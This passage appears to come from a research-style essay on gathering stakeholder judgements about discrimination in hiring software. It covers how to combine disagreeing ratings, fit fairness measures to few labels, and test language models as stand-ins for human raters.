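Trials of these protocols use questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts or quantities from a reference book. Second estimates are usually closer to the truth than first ones, and the group's average is usually more accurate than most members' estimates, though not on every question. Discussion spreads information that only some members had, and averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. For example, if three people estimate a distance of 65 km at 40, 70 and 100 km, their average is off by only 5 km. When three people rate a list of applicants at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, however, there is no true value to compare with their average of 0.4, so the trials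 cannot show that discussion makes ratings of discrimination more accurate.

Van Berkel and colleagues tried a similar sequence on a question of fairness. Sixty of their participants worked in groups of three. For each of 11 characteristics, members voted privately on whether the program should use it, discussed it by text chat and, if they had disagreed in the first vote, voted privately again. People changed their vote in 48 of the 222 second votes (21.6 per cent). Two members won over the third in 25 of the 74 split decisions, and one member won over the other two in 5. In 35, the group remained split with the same majority.

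Some of these changes look like learning. One participant pointed out that drunk driving is a more serious category of crime in some states than in others, so the category is weak evidence about the defendant. This convinced both other members. Other changes look more like deference. In half the groups, a randomly chosen leader decided when to move on. Members of those groups changed 30.2 per cent of their second votes, compared with 15.1 per cent in groups without a leader. The leaders had no extra information, and their groups did not take longer on average. Women in groups with a leader changed their votes about twice as often as men, but the difference was only just significant, and the test treated several votes by the same person as independent.

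Discussion may not have caused all of the change. Participants in the kidney studies changed their answers to contested pairs about as often without talking to anyone. The tasks are different, and people can more easily remember a vote cast a few minutes earlier. Still, to credit a discussion with changing people's minds, an organiser needs to know how often they would have changed them without it.

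Van Berkel and colleagues also found that groups with more varied members came closer to the majority vote of the whole study. The majority could be wrong, so this does not show that these groups judged better. For the same reason, an organiser should not aim for agreement in the second round. Unlike the teams that had to negotiate a single metric, raters can finish with different numbers.

### A plan for the hiring firm

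If the hiring firm wanted ratings it could defend to a critic, it would invite successful and rejected applicants, both women and men, as well as hiring managers and specialists in employment discrimination. They should start in separate groups, because a rejected applicant may not speak freely in front of a manager who could hire her next year. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, similarly held separate workshops for six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank. The firm could do the same and then pass anonymous ratings and reasons between the groups.

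The lists should cover the range of outcomes that the firm might produce. With 20 men and 20 women applying, 12 lists would be a reasonable start:

| Men selected | Women selected: same rate | Three-quarters of the men's rate | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Every entry is a possible outcome, and prule and cv vary separately across the grid. All three lists in the "half" column have a prule of 0.5, but their cv rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The list with 8 men and 6 women has the same cv as the one with 4 men and 2 women, but a better prule.

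Six more lists would cover what the selection rates leave out. Three of them swap the numbers for men and women, to test whether raters care which group loses. The other three keep the numbers of the original lists but change how many people in each group were qualified. For example, a list with 8 men and 8 women might include 8 qualified men but only 4 qualified women. The questionnaire should show how the firm decided who was qualified, so that raters who distrust the count can explain why.

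To measure consistency, the organiser would repeat six of the 18 lists before any discussion, including both clear and close cases and rearranging the applicants so that the lists look new. Each person would privately rate all 24 lists in random order. The group would then discuss only the lists on which ratings differ most, with a facilitator who has no stake in the result and does not push for agreement. Afterwards, everyone would privately rate those lists again. If ratings change more after the discussion than they did between the first two showings of similar lists, the discussion probably had an effect.

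A week later, the raters would judge the six repeated lists again. More sessions would reveal more, but people drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani's study, only 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. The organiser should supervise the ratings, in person if possible. One participant in a MAMMOth workshop admitted to using ChatGPT for some of the answers, and a measure fitted to such answers would partly reproduce a chatbot's output.

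The organiser should keep every rating from every round, with its time and its place in the order, because an average would hide who changed their mind. Raters who change a rating should note whether they learned a fact, reconsidered what matters or went along with the group. The records should also include each rater's role, the number of people who declined or dropped out, and the complete questionnaire and training material. A critic who suspects that the questions influenced the ratings can then change the wording, run the session with a new group and compare the results.

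## Combining judgements that disagree

A fitted measure needs one label for each case, but a panel supplies several ratings. Suppose five people rate the hiring firm's list of ten men and three women. Three rate it at 0.1, and the other two, women who applied for the job, rate it at 0.9. The mean is 0.42, the median is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.9, so the organiser can report low, moderate or severe discrimination by choosing a different rule. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos do not offer a rule for combining ratings. Their worked example has a single label per case, and they mention conflicting viewpoints only as a challenge in gathering feedback.

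Here the mean is a score that nobody on the panel gave. It gives every rater the same influence, and using it assumes that scores are comparable between raters, so that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 by one cancels a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 by another.

The median depends only on the middle of the ordered ratings. The two women therefore cannot raise it by exaggerating, but it also does not reflect how strongly they feel. If they had rated the list at 0.2, the median would still be 0.1.

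Taking the maximum score lets any one person declare a case discriminatory. This may suit an organiser who fears missing discrimination far more than raising a false alarm, but it means the least careful rater can decide the label. If each member of a panel of 50 carelessly scores 2 per cent of cases at 0.9, any given case has a 64 per cent chance of receiving at least one such score.

Whether the organiser should combine the ratings depends on why they differ. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should resolve disagreement that reflects noise and preserve disagreement that reflects real differences of view. Some disagreement is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between people who label text, cites a finding that raters answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time across four tasks.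 Averaging reduces this noise. But if the five raters would give much the same answers next week, noise cannot explain a gap of 0.8, and the mean is a compromise between two opinions rather than an estimate of a shared one.

### Giving the affected group more weight

A weighted mean multiplies each rating by a weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights:

label = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₅r₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

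If each woman has weight w and the others have weight 1, the label is (0.3 + 1.8w)/(3 + 2w). It is 0.42 when w is 1, 0.5 when w is 1.5 and 0.63 when w is 3.

If half the people the program judges are women, giving the women's judgements a weight of 1.5 only corrects for women making up two-fifths of the panel. A weight of 3 needs a further reason, such as that the women notice something the others miss, or that they bear the harm if the label is too low.

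Some evidence suggests that belonging to a group affects what people notice. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared ratings of online comments by African American and LGBTQ raters with those of people outside these groups, and found differences in several cases. Models trained on labels from raters in these groups could also outperform models trained on larger sets of labels from randomly assigned raters. But a model's measured performance depends on whose labels it is tested against, so this result doesn't determine whose ratings should count. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group. They may have understood the comments better or been quicker to take offence.

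Weighting judgements by group also treats the members of each group as interchangeable. Xu and Jurgens warn that a person's group does not reliably predict how that person will rate, so an organiser who triples the weight of every woman's judgement does so even for women who see no discrimination. Men who applied for the job are also subject to the program's decisions, so the organiser cannot decide who should get the extra weight just by asking who is "affected".

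No finite weight would raise the label to 0.9. An organiser who wants to protect a minority whatever its size could instead average the ratings within each group and use the highest group average. This gives 0.9 here, and one careless rater in a larger group would have much less influence than under the plain maximum.

### Looking for one true label

An organiser can also estimate each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. They assume that every case has one true category, and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer when a given category is the true one. With two categories, "discriminatory" and "not discriminatory", the organiser would proceed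 as follows:

1. Guess the true category of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each rater's error rates and how common each category is.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each case is discriminatory.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before. In the notation of Xu and Jurgens, the aim is to maximise

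Σᵢ log Σ_z p(z) Πⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ)

where z runs over the possible true categories of case i, yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer and aⱼ stands for that rater's error rates.

Suppose the five raters sort ten lists. They all call four lists not discriminatory and two discriminatory. They split over the other four, with both women saying yes and the other three saying no. By majority vote, eight lists are not discriminatory. The three have then made no errors, while the women have raised a false alarm on four of the eight lists, an error rate of 50 per cent. Step 3 compares two numbers for each contested list:

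- not discriminatory: 0.8 × 1³ × 0.5² = 0.2
- discriminatory: 0.2 × 0³ × 1² = 0

The second number is zero because, on the current guesses, the three have never missed a discriminatory list. The procedure therefore gives a 100 per cent probability that the list is not discriminatory, although the raters split three to two, and further rounds change nothing. It also classes the two women as poor raters.

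Weighting raters by their estimated error rates is reasonable if the question has a factual answer, such as whether an application arrived before the deadline. It can even improve on a vote by overruling a majority of raters who are often wrong on other questions. But *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people may disagree about subjective matters such as hate speech because they hold different values. In that case, the "error rate" measures little more than how often a person disagrees with the majority.

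Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They created 150 raters, assigned 80 per cent to a majority and 20 per cent to a minority, and gave each of 500 items five ratings. As the two groups disagreed about more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods recovered fewer of the minority's true opinions, but remained accurate for the majority. NUTMEG, which estimates a separate true label for each group as well as each rater's reliability, recovered most of both groups' opinions. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the raters matched the model's assumptions, either giving their group's shared opinion or answering at random. Members of real groups also disagree with one another, and NUTMEG provides no rule for combining the two groups' labels.

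### Separating the rater from the case

Perhaps the two women use higher numbers than everyone else. Rasch models separate such personal tendencies from the level of the case. The best-known example on a contested subject is the Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected 11,143 Americans' ratings of 50,070 social media comments.

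Raters did not give each comment a score for hatefulness. They answered ten questions about it, such as whether it was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, and whether it called for violence or genocide. Most questions had five ordered answers. Kennedy and colleagues combined the answers into a continuous scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide, using the formula

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

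Here pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. θ is the comment's hatefulness. δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high for the question about genocide because few comments call for genocide. α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the added difficulty of answer k. The word "severity" can mislead, because a more severe rater has a higher threshold and is less likely to find a comment hateful, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters*.

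If δ and τ are both 0 for a yes-or-no question and a comment has a θ of 1, a rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 2 and says yes 88 per cent of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0 and says yes half the time. Their different answers are consistent with the same θ. Kennedy and colleagues therefore require raters to interpret the questions consistently, but not to agree with each other. Each person rated 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set, so that the researchers could use the model to compare raters who otherwise saw different comments.

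An organiser at the hiring firm could similarly ask several questions about each list, from whether women had a worse chance to whether the program almost excluded them. The resulting θ would have no upper or lower limit, so the organiser would also need a way to convert it into a truth value.

Even after the adjustment for severity, the score of every list depends on who is on the panel, much as it does with a plain mean. Adding the same amount to every θ and every α leaves the formula unchanged, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether the two women are too sensitive or the other three are not sensitive enough. Someone has to fix the zero point, for instance by setting the panel's average severity to 0.

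A single severity score for each rater also cannot represent people who rank cases differently. The manager rated two of the earlier lists at 0.1 and 0.5, and the applicant rated them at 0.5 and 0.1. A model that allows only for the level of each list and the severity of each rater would give both lists the same level and both raters the same severity, so its estimates would not show the disagreement. Sachdeva and Barreto's finding about racial identity is a milder case, because a rater's threshold depended on whom the comment was about. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) allowed for this by fitting a separate Rasch model to the comments about each of eight social groups, which gave each participant eight scores. It also renamed the usual "ability" score a "tendency", because it did not assume a correct answer.

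In the Rasch tradition, a poor fit is a reason to re-examine the questions, the raters or the concept rather than change the model. If managers and applicants rank the lists differently, the organiser should take this as evidence that the two groups are not measuring the same thing.

Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that a scale works either. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the ten questions, the models agreed well about violence, but their use of the five answers did not follow a sensible order. The human ratings had a similar problem with the genocide question, which the project reduced from five answers to two. A scale from 0 to 1 may also offer more steps than raters can use.

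### Predicting each rater and choosing a panel

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user of a system decide openly whose judgements count. They worked with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9 per cent of the time. Their method has four steps:

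1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, from its text, the rater's past ratings and characteristics such as gender and politics.
2. The user fills 12 jury seats by type of person, for example six women and six men.
3. The program repeatedly draws raters who fit the description, and averages the predicted scores of each jury.
4. The verdict is the median of these averages.

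Taking the median limits the error when the model mispredicts a few jurors, but not when it mispredicts most of them. The program also shows how each juror would vote and finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities each composed a jury. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. These changes altered 14 per cent of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' judgements were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model trained on combined labels.

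Choosing the jury's composition is much the same as choosing weights. If s of the 12 jurors rate a list at 0.9 and the rest rate it at 0.1, the average is 0.1 + 0.067s, which is 0.3 when s is 3 and 0.7 when s is 9. The user still has to decide whose view should prevail, but anyone can see that choice and try a different composition.

Researchers have since improved the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a model that matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested, and it trained about twice as fast. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a large language model can predict a particular person's ratings effectively from examples in its prompt.

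The predictions are less accurate for the people whom a jury is supposed to bring in. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual raters on 46 datasets, though not jury learning itself. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed with others more often, and each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the mean squared error by about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. If predictions for a typical rater are off by 0.2, those for a rater one standard deviation more dissenting would be off by about 0.25. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference, so asking dissenters to rate more cases may not help. A jury of predicted dissenters could therefore be less reliable than it appears, and the hiring firm should use real ratings wherever it has them.

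### Averaging before or after the fit

With few raters and inputs, the firm can fit a weighted sum for each person, which is simpler than jury learning. In the earlier example, 0.5c + 2t reproduced the manager's labels and 2.5c + 0.4t the applicant's, where c is cv and t is the gap in true positive rates. The average of the two formulas is 1.5c + 1.2t. If the organiser instead averages the two people's labels first, both lists get 0.3, and fitting these labels gives the same formula.

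This is true of least squares in general, as long as everyone rates the same cases. Put the candidate measures in a matrix X, with one row per case, and a person's labels in a column y. The best weights are then

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The matrix that multiplies y depends only on the cases, so it is the same for all raters. Multiplying each rater's labels by this matrix and then averaging the results is therefore the same as averaging the labels first and then multiplying. This also holds for a weighted mean if the organiser uses the same weights either way, but generally not for medians or maximums.

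If people rate different cases, X differs between them, so the two methods can give different results. Suppose the manager and the applicant each rate only one list. The manager gives 0.1 to a list with a cv of 0.2, and the applicant gives 0.7 to a list with a cv of 0.4. Fitting a multiple of cv to each label separately gives 0.5 and 1.75, which average 1.125. Fitting one multiple to both labels gives 1.5.

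For neural networks, averaging the fitted parameters is generally not equivalent to training on the averaged labels, even when everyone rates the same cases. Suppose a small network multiplies cv by one adjustable number and then by another. One person's network might end up with 0.5 and 2, and another's with 2 and 0.5. Both return cv unchanged, but a network with the averaged numbers, 1.25 and 1.25, returns about 1.56 times cv. The organiser can average the networks' outputs instead. If every network reproduces its labels exactly, the averaged outputs match the averaged labels on the cases people rated, but on new cases they will generally differ from the outputs of a network trained on the averaged labels.

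Cut-offs cause a similar problem. Suppose the firm flags any list that scores 0.4 or more. The five raters' mean is 0.42, so the firm flags the list. But if the organiser applies the cut-off to each person's rating and then takes a vote, the list passes three to two.

If the formula is a weighted sum and the ratings are complete, the organiser can fit each person separately and calculate the average later without losing anything. But the average can be a poor compromise. The manager and the applicant each see a large difference between the two lists, in opposite directions, and the combined formula scores both lists at 0.3.

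### When majorities contradict each other

A panel can also contradict itself when it votes on reasons as well as conclusions. Suppose three raters agree that the list of ten men and three women is free of discrimination if the firm's count of qualified applicants is reliable and only qualified applicants should be compared, because the true positive rates are then equal. They also agree that the list is discriminatory if either condition fails.

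| | Is the count reliable? | Compare only qualified applicants? | Is the list free of discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant | No | Yes | No |
| Specialist | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and List (2012) describes it as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, in which a majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* distinguishes two ways to avoid the dilemma. A group can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and ignore the premises.

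Having stakeholders vote on how to measure discrimination is like having them vote on the premises, while collecting their ratings of cases is like having them vote on the conclusion. The same three people would therefore find the list non-discriminatory if the firm asked them to choose a metric, but discriminatory if it asked them to judge the result. The two methods can disagree even when everyone understands the metrics and rates carefully.

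Changing the voting rule would not remove the difficulty. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, for questions connected in this way, only a dictatorship meets four conditions: the rule accepts any consistent opinions, always gives a complete and consistent answer, decides each question solely from people's answers to that question, and respects unanimity. Voting on the premises does not meet the third condition.

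Belief merging, a technique from computer science, can also give it up, by choosing the consistent set of answers closest to everyone's. In this example it produces a tie, because adopting any one person's three answers requires changing four of the panel's nine answers, and rejecting both premises requires changing five. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say that nobody had yet applied belief merging to definitions of fairness.

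Averaging numbers can run into the same conflict. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average is 0.67 for each premise and 0.33 for the conclusion. The conclusion derived from the averaged premises depends on the logic used. Gödel logic takes the lower value and gives 0.67, Product logic multiplies the values and gives 0.44, and Łukasiewicz logic adds them, subtracts 1 and gives 0.33. Only Łukasiewicz logic matches the average conclusion here, but if a fourth rater rejects both premises, it gives 0 while the average conclusion is 0.25.

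### Negotiating a label or calculating one

The five raters could instead talk until they agree on a label. As they talk, the women can explain what they saw, and the others can ask for missing facts. If everyone accepts 0.5, the organiser can say that the panel endorsed the label, which would not be true of a calculated 0.42.

But a group may negotiate its way to 0.5 only because some people gave up. The experiments with discussion groups suggested that people sometimes defer to whoever leads the conversation. A critic can repeat a calculation to check it, or try other weights, but can't rerun a negotiation with the same people in the same state of mind.

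The firm could choose the rule by negotiation and then apply it by calculation. It should settle the rule before anyone rates a list, because once the panel knows that the three gave 0.1 and the two gave 0.9, everyone can see which rule favours their side.

Whichever method the organiser uses, the individual ratings can't be recovered if only the combined label is kept. Ratings of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.42, and so do ratings of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.45, although the first panel is divided and the second nearly agrees. A fitted measure that returns 0.42 has a fit deviation of zero for both panels. It is within 0.03 of every individual rating in the second panel, but in the first it is off by 0.32 for three people and 0.48 for the other two. Stakeholders who check only the combined deviations would approve a measure that matches nobody's judgement.

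Combining labels also discards information that the model could learn from. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on combined labels had low confidence on texts that raters disagreed about, and that training on several labels per text increased the models' confidence on those texts.

Researchers now often keep the disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a competition for models that do this, with one task to predict the share of raters who would give each answer and another to predict particular people's answers. The shares would show that the hiring panel split three to two, but not that the two were the women who had applied for the job. The organiser should therefore publish applicants' and managers' scores separately alongside any combined score.

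## Whether a model can learn the judgements from few labels

Once the panel at the hiring firm has settled its labels, the organiser can look up the score of any rated list. The firm needs a fitted measure only for unrated lists, such as next month's selections. Small fit deviations on the rated lists are useful only if they are evidence of how well the measure scores the unrated ones.

### Five labels and 257 numbers

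The network that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos trained on five labels has 257 adjustable numbers, three for each of its 64 hidden units and 65 for the output. It could have matched swapped labels just as well, with 0 for the firm that hired only men and 1 for the firm with equal rates. Its agreement with the real labels is therefore no evidence that it has learned what the raters care about.

Large networks often predict new cases well even when they have more parameters than examples, so the parameter count does not prove that the network is wrong.

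A much smaller function can also match every label and still be wrong. With a for 1 − prule and c for cv, this formula reproduces all five labels in the consistent version of the example:

score = 3.1a − 4.25c + 5ac − 2.85a²

The exact formula agrees with the panel on every list it rated, while the weighted sum, 0.27a + 0.74c, missed one label by 8 points. But for the firm that selected 10 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women, the weighted sum gives 0.17 and the exact formula gives 0.75. If the firm selects the same ten men and no women, the weighted sum rises to 0.34, while the exact formula falls to about 0.33. Nobody would accept a measure that shows less discrimination when a firm rejects every woman, as the exact formula does here.

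### Leaving one case out

The standard remedy is to fit the measure without some of the labels and see how well it predicts them. With only five cases, the organiser can leave out each one in turn and refit the weighted sum to the other four:

| Selection rates of the case left out | Label | Score when fitted to all five | Score when fitted to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
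| 0.2 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The average miss rises from 3 points to 9. Without the first case, the formula becomes 0.22a + 0.95c and returns 116 per cent for a firm that selects every man and no woman, which is off the scale. None of the other four cases has a cv above 0.25, so the formula is extrapolating to four times that value. An organiser who caps scores at 100 per cent would get the right answer here by luck and might not notice the problem.

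So even the simple formula depends heavily on individual labels. The second row is more worrying in practice, because 0.58 looks like an ordinary score.

### What researchers have learned from real ratings

Researchers have tested learned judgements on new cases, but mostly to learn when two individuals count as similar, which individual fairness requires someone to decide. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and did not rush. Each rated the same 200 defendants from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to commit another crime within two years.

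The researchers assumed that defendants with close ratings were similar. If a rater gave three defendants 2, 3 and 5, they treated the first as more similar to the second than to the third. Three algorithms each learned a distance between defendants from 140 cases, and the researchers tested each distance on the other 60. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. They compared the learned distances with two that ignored the ratings, one that weighted all characteristics equally and one that corrected for correlations between them.

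The learned distances were significantly better at predicting which of two defendants was more similar to a third. They were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the five nearest neighbours. In a further test on COMPAS's own risk scores, the equal-weight distance got between 31 and 40 per cent of the comparisons wrong, and the best learned distance between 29 and 38 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this a large margin, but the gaps are 2 to 5 points and the variation they report is about 3 to 6. (The study's accuracy figure of 62.4 per cent describes the raters, and is the share of cases in which they correctly judged whether a defendant would reoffend.)

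The 140 cases produced a modest improvement, and it is not clear that the algorithms learned about fairness. Wang and colleagues assume that people's judgements contain the fairness metric those people believe in, but they asked participants about reoffending and paid them a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do. The ratings also did not capture everything participants thought was right. Of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, one participant would have granted bail to 76.5 per cent and another to none.

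A smaller study came closer to measuring discrimination, because its participants rated whole systems on their results for two groups. In *How Do Algorithmic Fairness Metrics Align with Human Judgement?*, Constantin, Dück and colleagues asked six people to judge eight programs that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Each person rated the programs on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant completely fair and either extreme meant totally unfair to one of the two groups. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the programs with the rankings from six standard metrics.

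Statistical parity (equal selection rates) came closest to the participants' rankings. Its average rank correlation with them was 0.71 for race and 0.43 for sex, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Without ties, 0.71 means that a participant and the metric put about 24 of the 28 possible pairs of programs in the same order. No other metric got above 0.2. In the MAMMOth ranking exercise, by contrast, stakeholders cared least about equal selection rates. The way the programs were shown may explain the difference. Participants judged each program on two kinds of screen, one with only its predictions and one that also included the correct answers. Statistical parity was the only metric the researchers assigned to the first kind, where participants could hardly follow any other metric because they saw only who was selected.

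All six participants were white men. Constantin and colleagues say the sample is too small for any conclusion and recommend more than 200 people. They compared the ratings only with existing metrics, so the study cannot show whether a metric fitted to the ratings would have predicted them better.

### What a guarantee costs

Theorists have asked how many answers it takes to learn a person's sense of similarity with guaranteed accuracy. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes an arbiter who is fair-minded, knows the field, answers consistently and does not change her mind. If there are several arbiters, they all agree. They answer easy questions, such as whether applicant A is more like B or C, and hard ones, which require a numerical distance between two applicants.

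Her guarantee is one-sided. Individual fairness limits how differently a program may treat two people to the distance between them. If a program uses a distance that is too small, it treats them more alike than it has to, which breaks no promise. Ilvento therefore only requires that the learned distance D′ never exceed the true distance D by more than a small error α:

D′(u, v) ≤ D(u, v) + α

A distance of 0 for everybody would pass, so she also wants a good share of the pairs to keep most of their true distance. The method works as follows:

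1. Choose one applicant as a representative.
2. Use easy questions to sort everyone else by their distance from the representative.
3. Ask for the numerical distance of the first and the last person in the order.
4. If the two numbers differ by more than α, split the order in half and repeat step 3 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that range the smaller number.
5. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from the representative.

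A group of 200 applicants contains 19,900 pairs. Sorting the applicants by their distance from one representative takes roughly 1,200 easy questions and, for an α of 0.1, on the order of ten hard ones. This is far fewer hard questions than asking about every pair, but one representative is rarely enough, because two very different people can be equally far from her and would then appear identical. Ilvento's formula for the size of a random set of representatives is (1/b) ln(1/(bδ)), where b is the share of the population close to a typical person and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If b is 4 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, the formula gives 155 representatives, each with her own ordering, which saves little in a group of 200. Ilvento describes ways to reduce the number of questions, but stresses that she wanted to prove the approach possible rather than find the most efficient method.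 Extending the result to people outside the sample also requires assuming that a program can learn to tell who lies within a given distance of a representative.

The panel at the hiring firm is very different from this arbiter. Ilvento also analyses a version in which the arbiter may say that a comparison is too close to decide and may make limited errors in her numbers, but this version does not cover a manager and an applicant who keep disagreeing.

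Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) allow for more mistakes in a later paper, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. They use only the easy questions, and assume that experts answer more reliably when the two squared distances differ more, so that an expert picks the closer person 73 per cent of the time if they differ by 1 and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3. The researchers prove that their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of individuals grows.

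The test used simulated answers. For 120 artificial individuals with 20 characteristics each, a computer gave about 840,000 answers, covering a random half of all possible questions. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than 2,300 hours. The simulation shows that the method can recover an existing pattern given plenty of data, but not that people's judgements follow such a pattern or that a firm could afford to collect enough answers to find it.

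In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people mostly agree about what is fair. One of their methods takes groups of examples that people consider comparable and learns to ignore the differences within each group. Part of its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving that part takes four times as many. If people grouped together cases that differ in something relevant, another part of the error remains however many examples there are. Their second method learns from yes-or-no answers about pairs of examples and is less affected by such mistakes.

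An organiser measuring discrimination could borrow the easy questions and ask raters which of two lists is more discriminatory. Each rater would need at least about 50 comparisons to sort 18 lists this way, and would then have to score only a few of them. Ilvento's one-sided guarantee would have to be reversed, though, because a measure that underestimates discrimination lets a bad outcome through. The organiser would want a measure that seldom scores a list lower than the panel would have.

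### Using the judgements without a measure

A firm can use people's judgements to constrain its software without fitting a measure. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked people about pairs of individuals. For each pair, a person could say that the two must get the same treatment, that a particular one must do at least as well as the other, or that there is no constraint. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that mostly respects these answers.

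Suppose half the panel thinks a woman should have at least as good a chance as a particular man, and the model gives her 50 per cent and him 80. If the firm permits a difference of 10 points, the excess is 20 points, and the algorithm counts half of it because half the panel asked for the constraint. The algorithm keeps the average of these weighted excesses over all the pairs below a limit. The judgements need not follow any formula or even be consistent with one another. Jung and colleagues prove that if a model rarely breaks the constraints in a large enough sample, it will rarely break them for new pairs from the same population.

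In a trial of this approach with 43 people and the COMPAS data, participants differed a great deal in what they considered fair and in how far their answers conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of that conflict came from a small fraction of the pairwise constraints, which suggests that a firm could discuss those few with the people who asked for them.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) also avoids learning a metric. It uses star ratings of neighbourhoods and rankings of defendants within their own group to build a network linking cases that deserve similar treatment.

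These methods suit a firm that is still building its program. They are less useful to an auditor who wants to know how discriminatory last year's lists were, because they check guarantees about pairs of people and do not rate the gap between two groups.

### Can a language model supply the missing labels?

An organiser with five human labels might ask a language model to rate another 500 lists. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models as stand-ins for people on a related question, the fair division of goods. In each case, four people share ten items, and one of them says whether she accepts her share or would rather swap. The researchers gave the models the same 372 questions that 150 people had answered, in the same order.

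Models gave the same answer as the corresponding person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. They matched best on very small and very large shares, where people also agree with one another. In between, the models were stricter and rejected many shares that people accepted. More capable models did no better, and the newest one tested, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61 per cent of answers. When Han and colleagues trained two models further on the human answers, one improved mainly by giving the most common answer, and the other's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent on the questions about swapping.

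This evidence is indirect because it concerns dividing goods, not judging discrimination. Still, it suggests that models would be least reliable on the disputed lists for which a firm most needs ratings. A measure fitted to 500 model-generated labels would also have a small held-out error, because a model that applies one strict rule is easy to imitate, but that error would not show how well the measure matches people's judgements.

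Even piloting a questionnaire on a model may mislead the organiser. People accepted 73 per cent of shares when asked whether a share was acceptable, but kept only 31 per cent when offered a swap. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 25 per cent to 46. An organiser who piloted the two wordings on that model would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Predicting a rater's next answer from her earlier ones, as some of the work on disagreement does, is less risky because the organiser can check the predictions against her later answers.

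### Getting more out of a small set of labels

The firm can reduce the number of labels it needs by restricting what the measure can do, most simply by using few inputs. If an organiser tests 20 irrelevant inputs separately at the usual 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter. The workshop should therefore choose the inputs, for reasons it can state, before anyone looks at the ratings.

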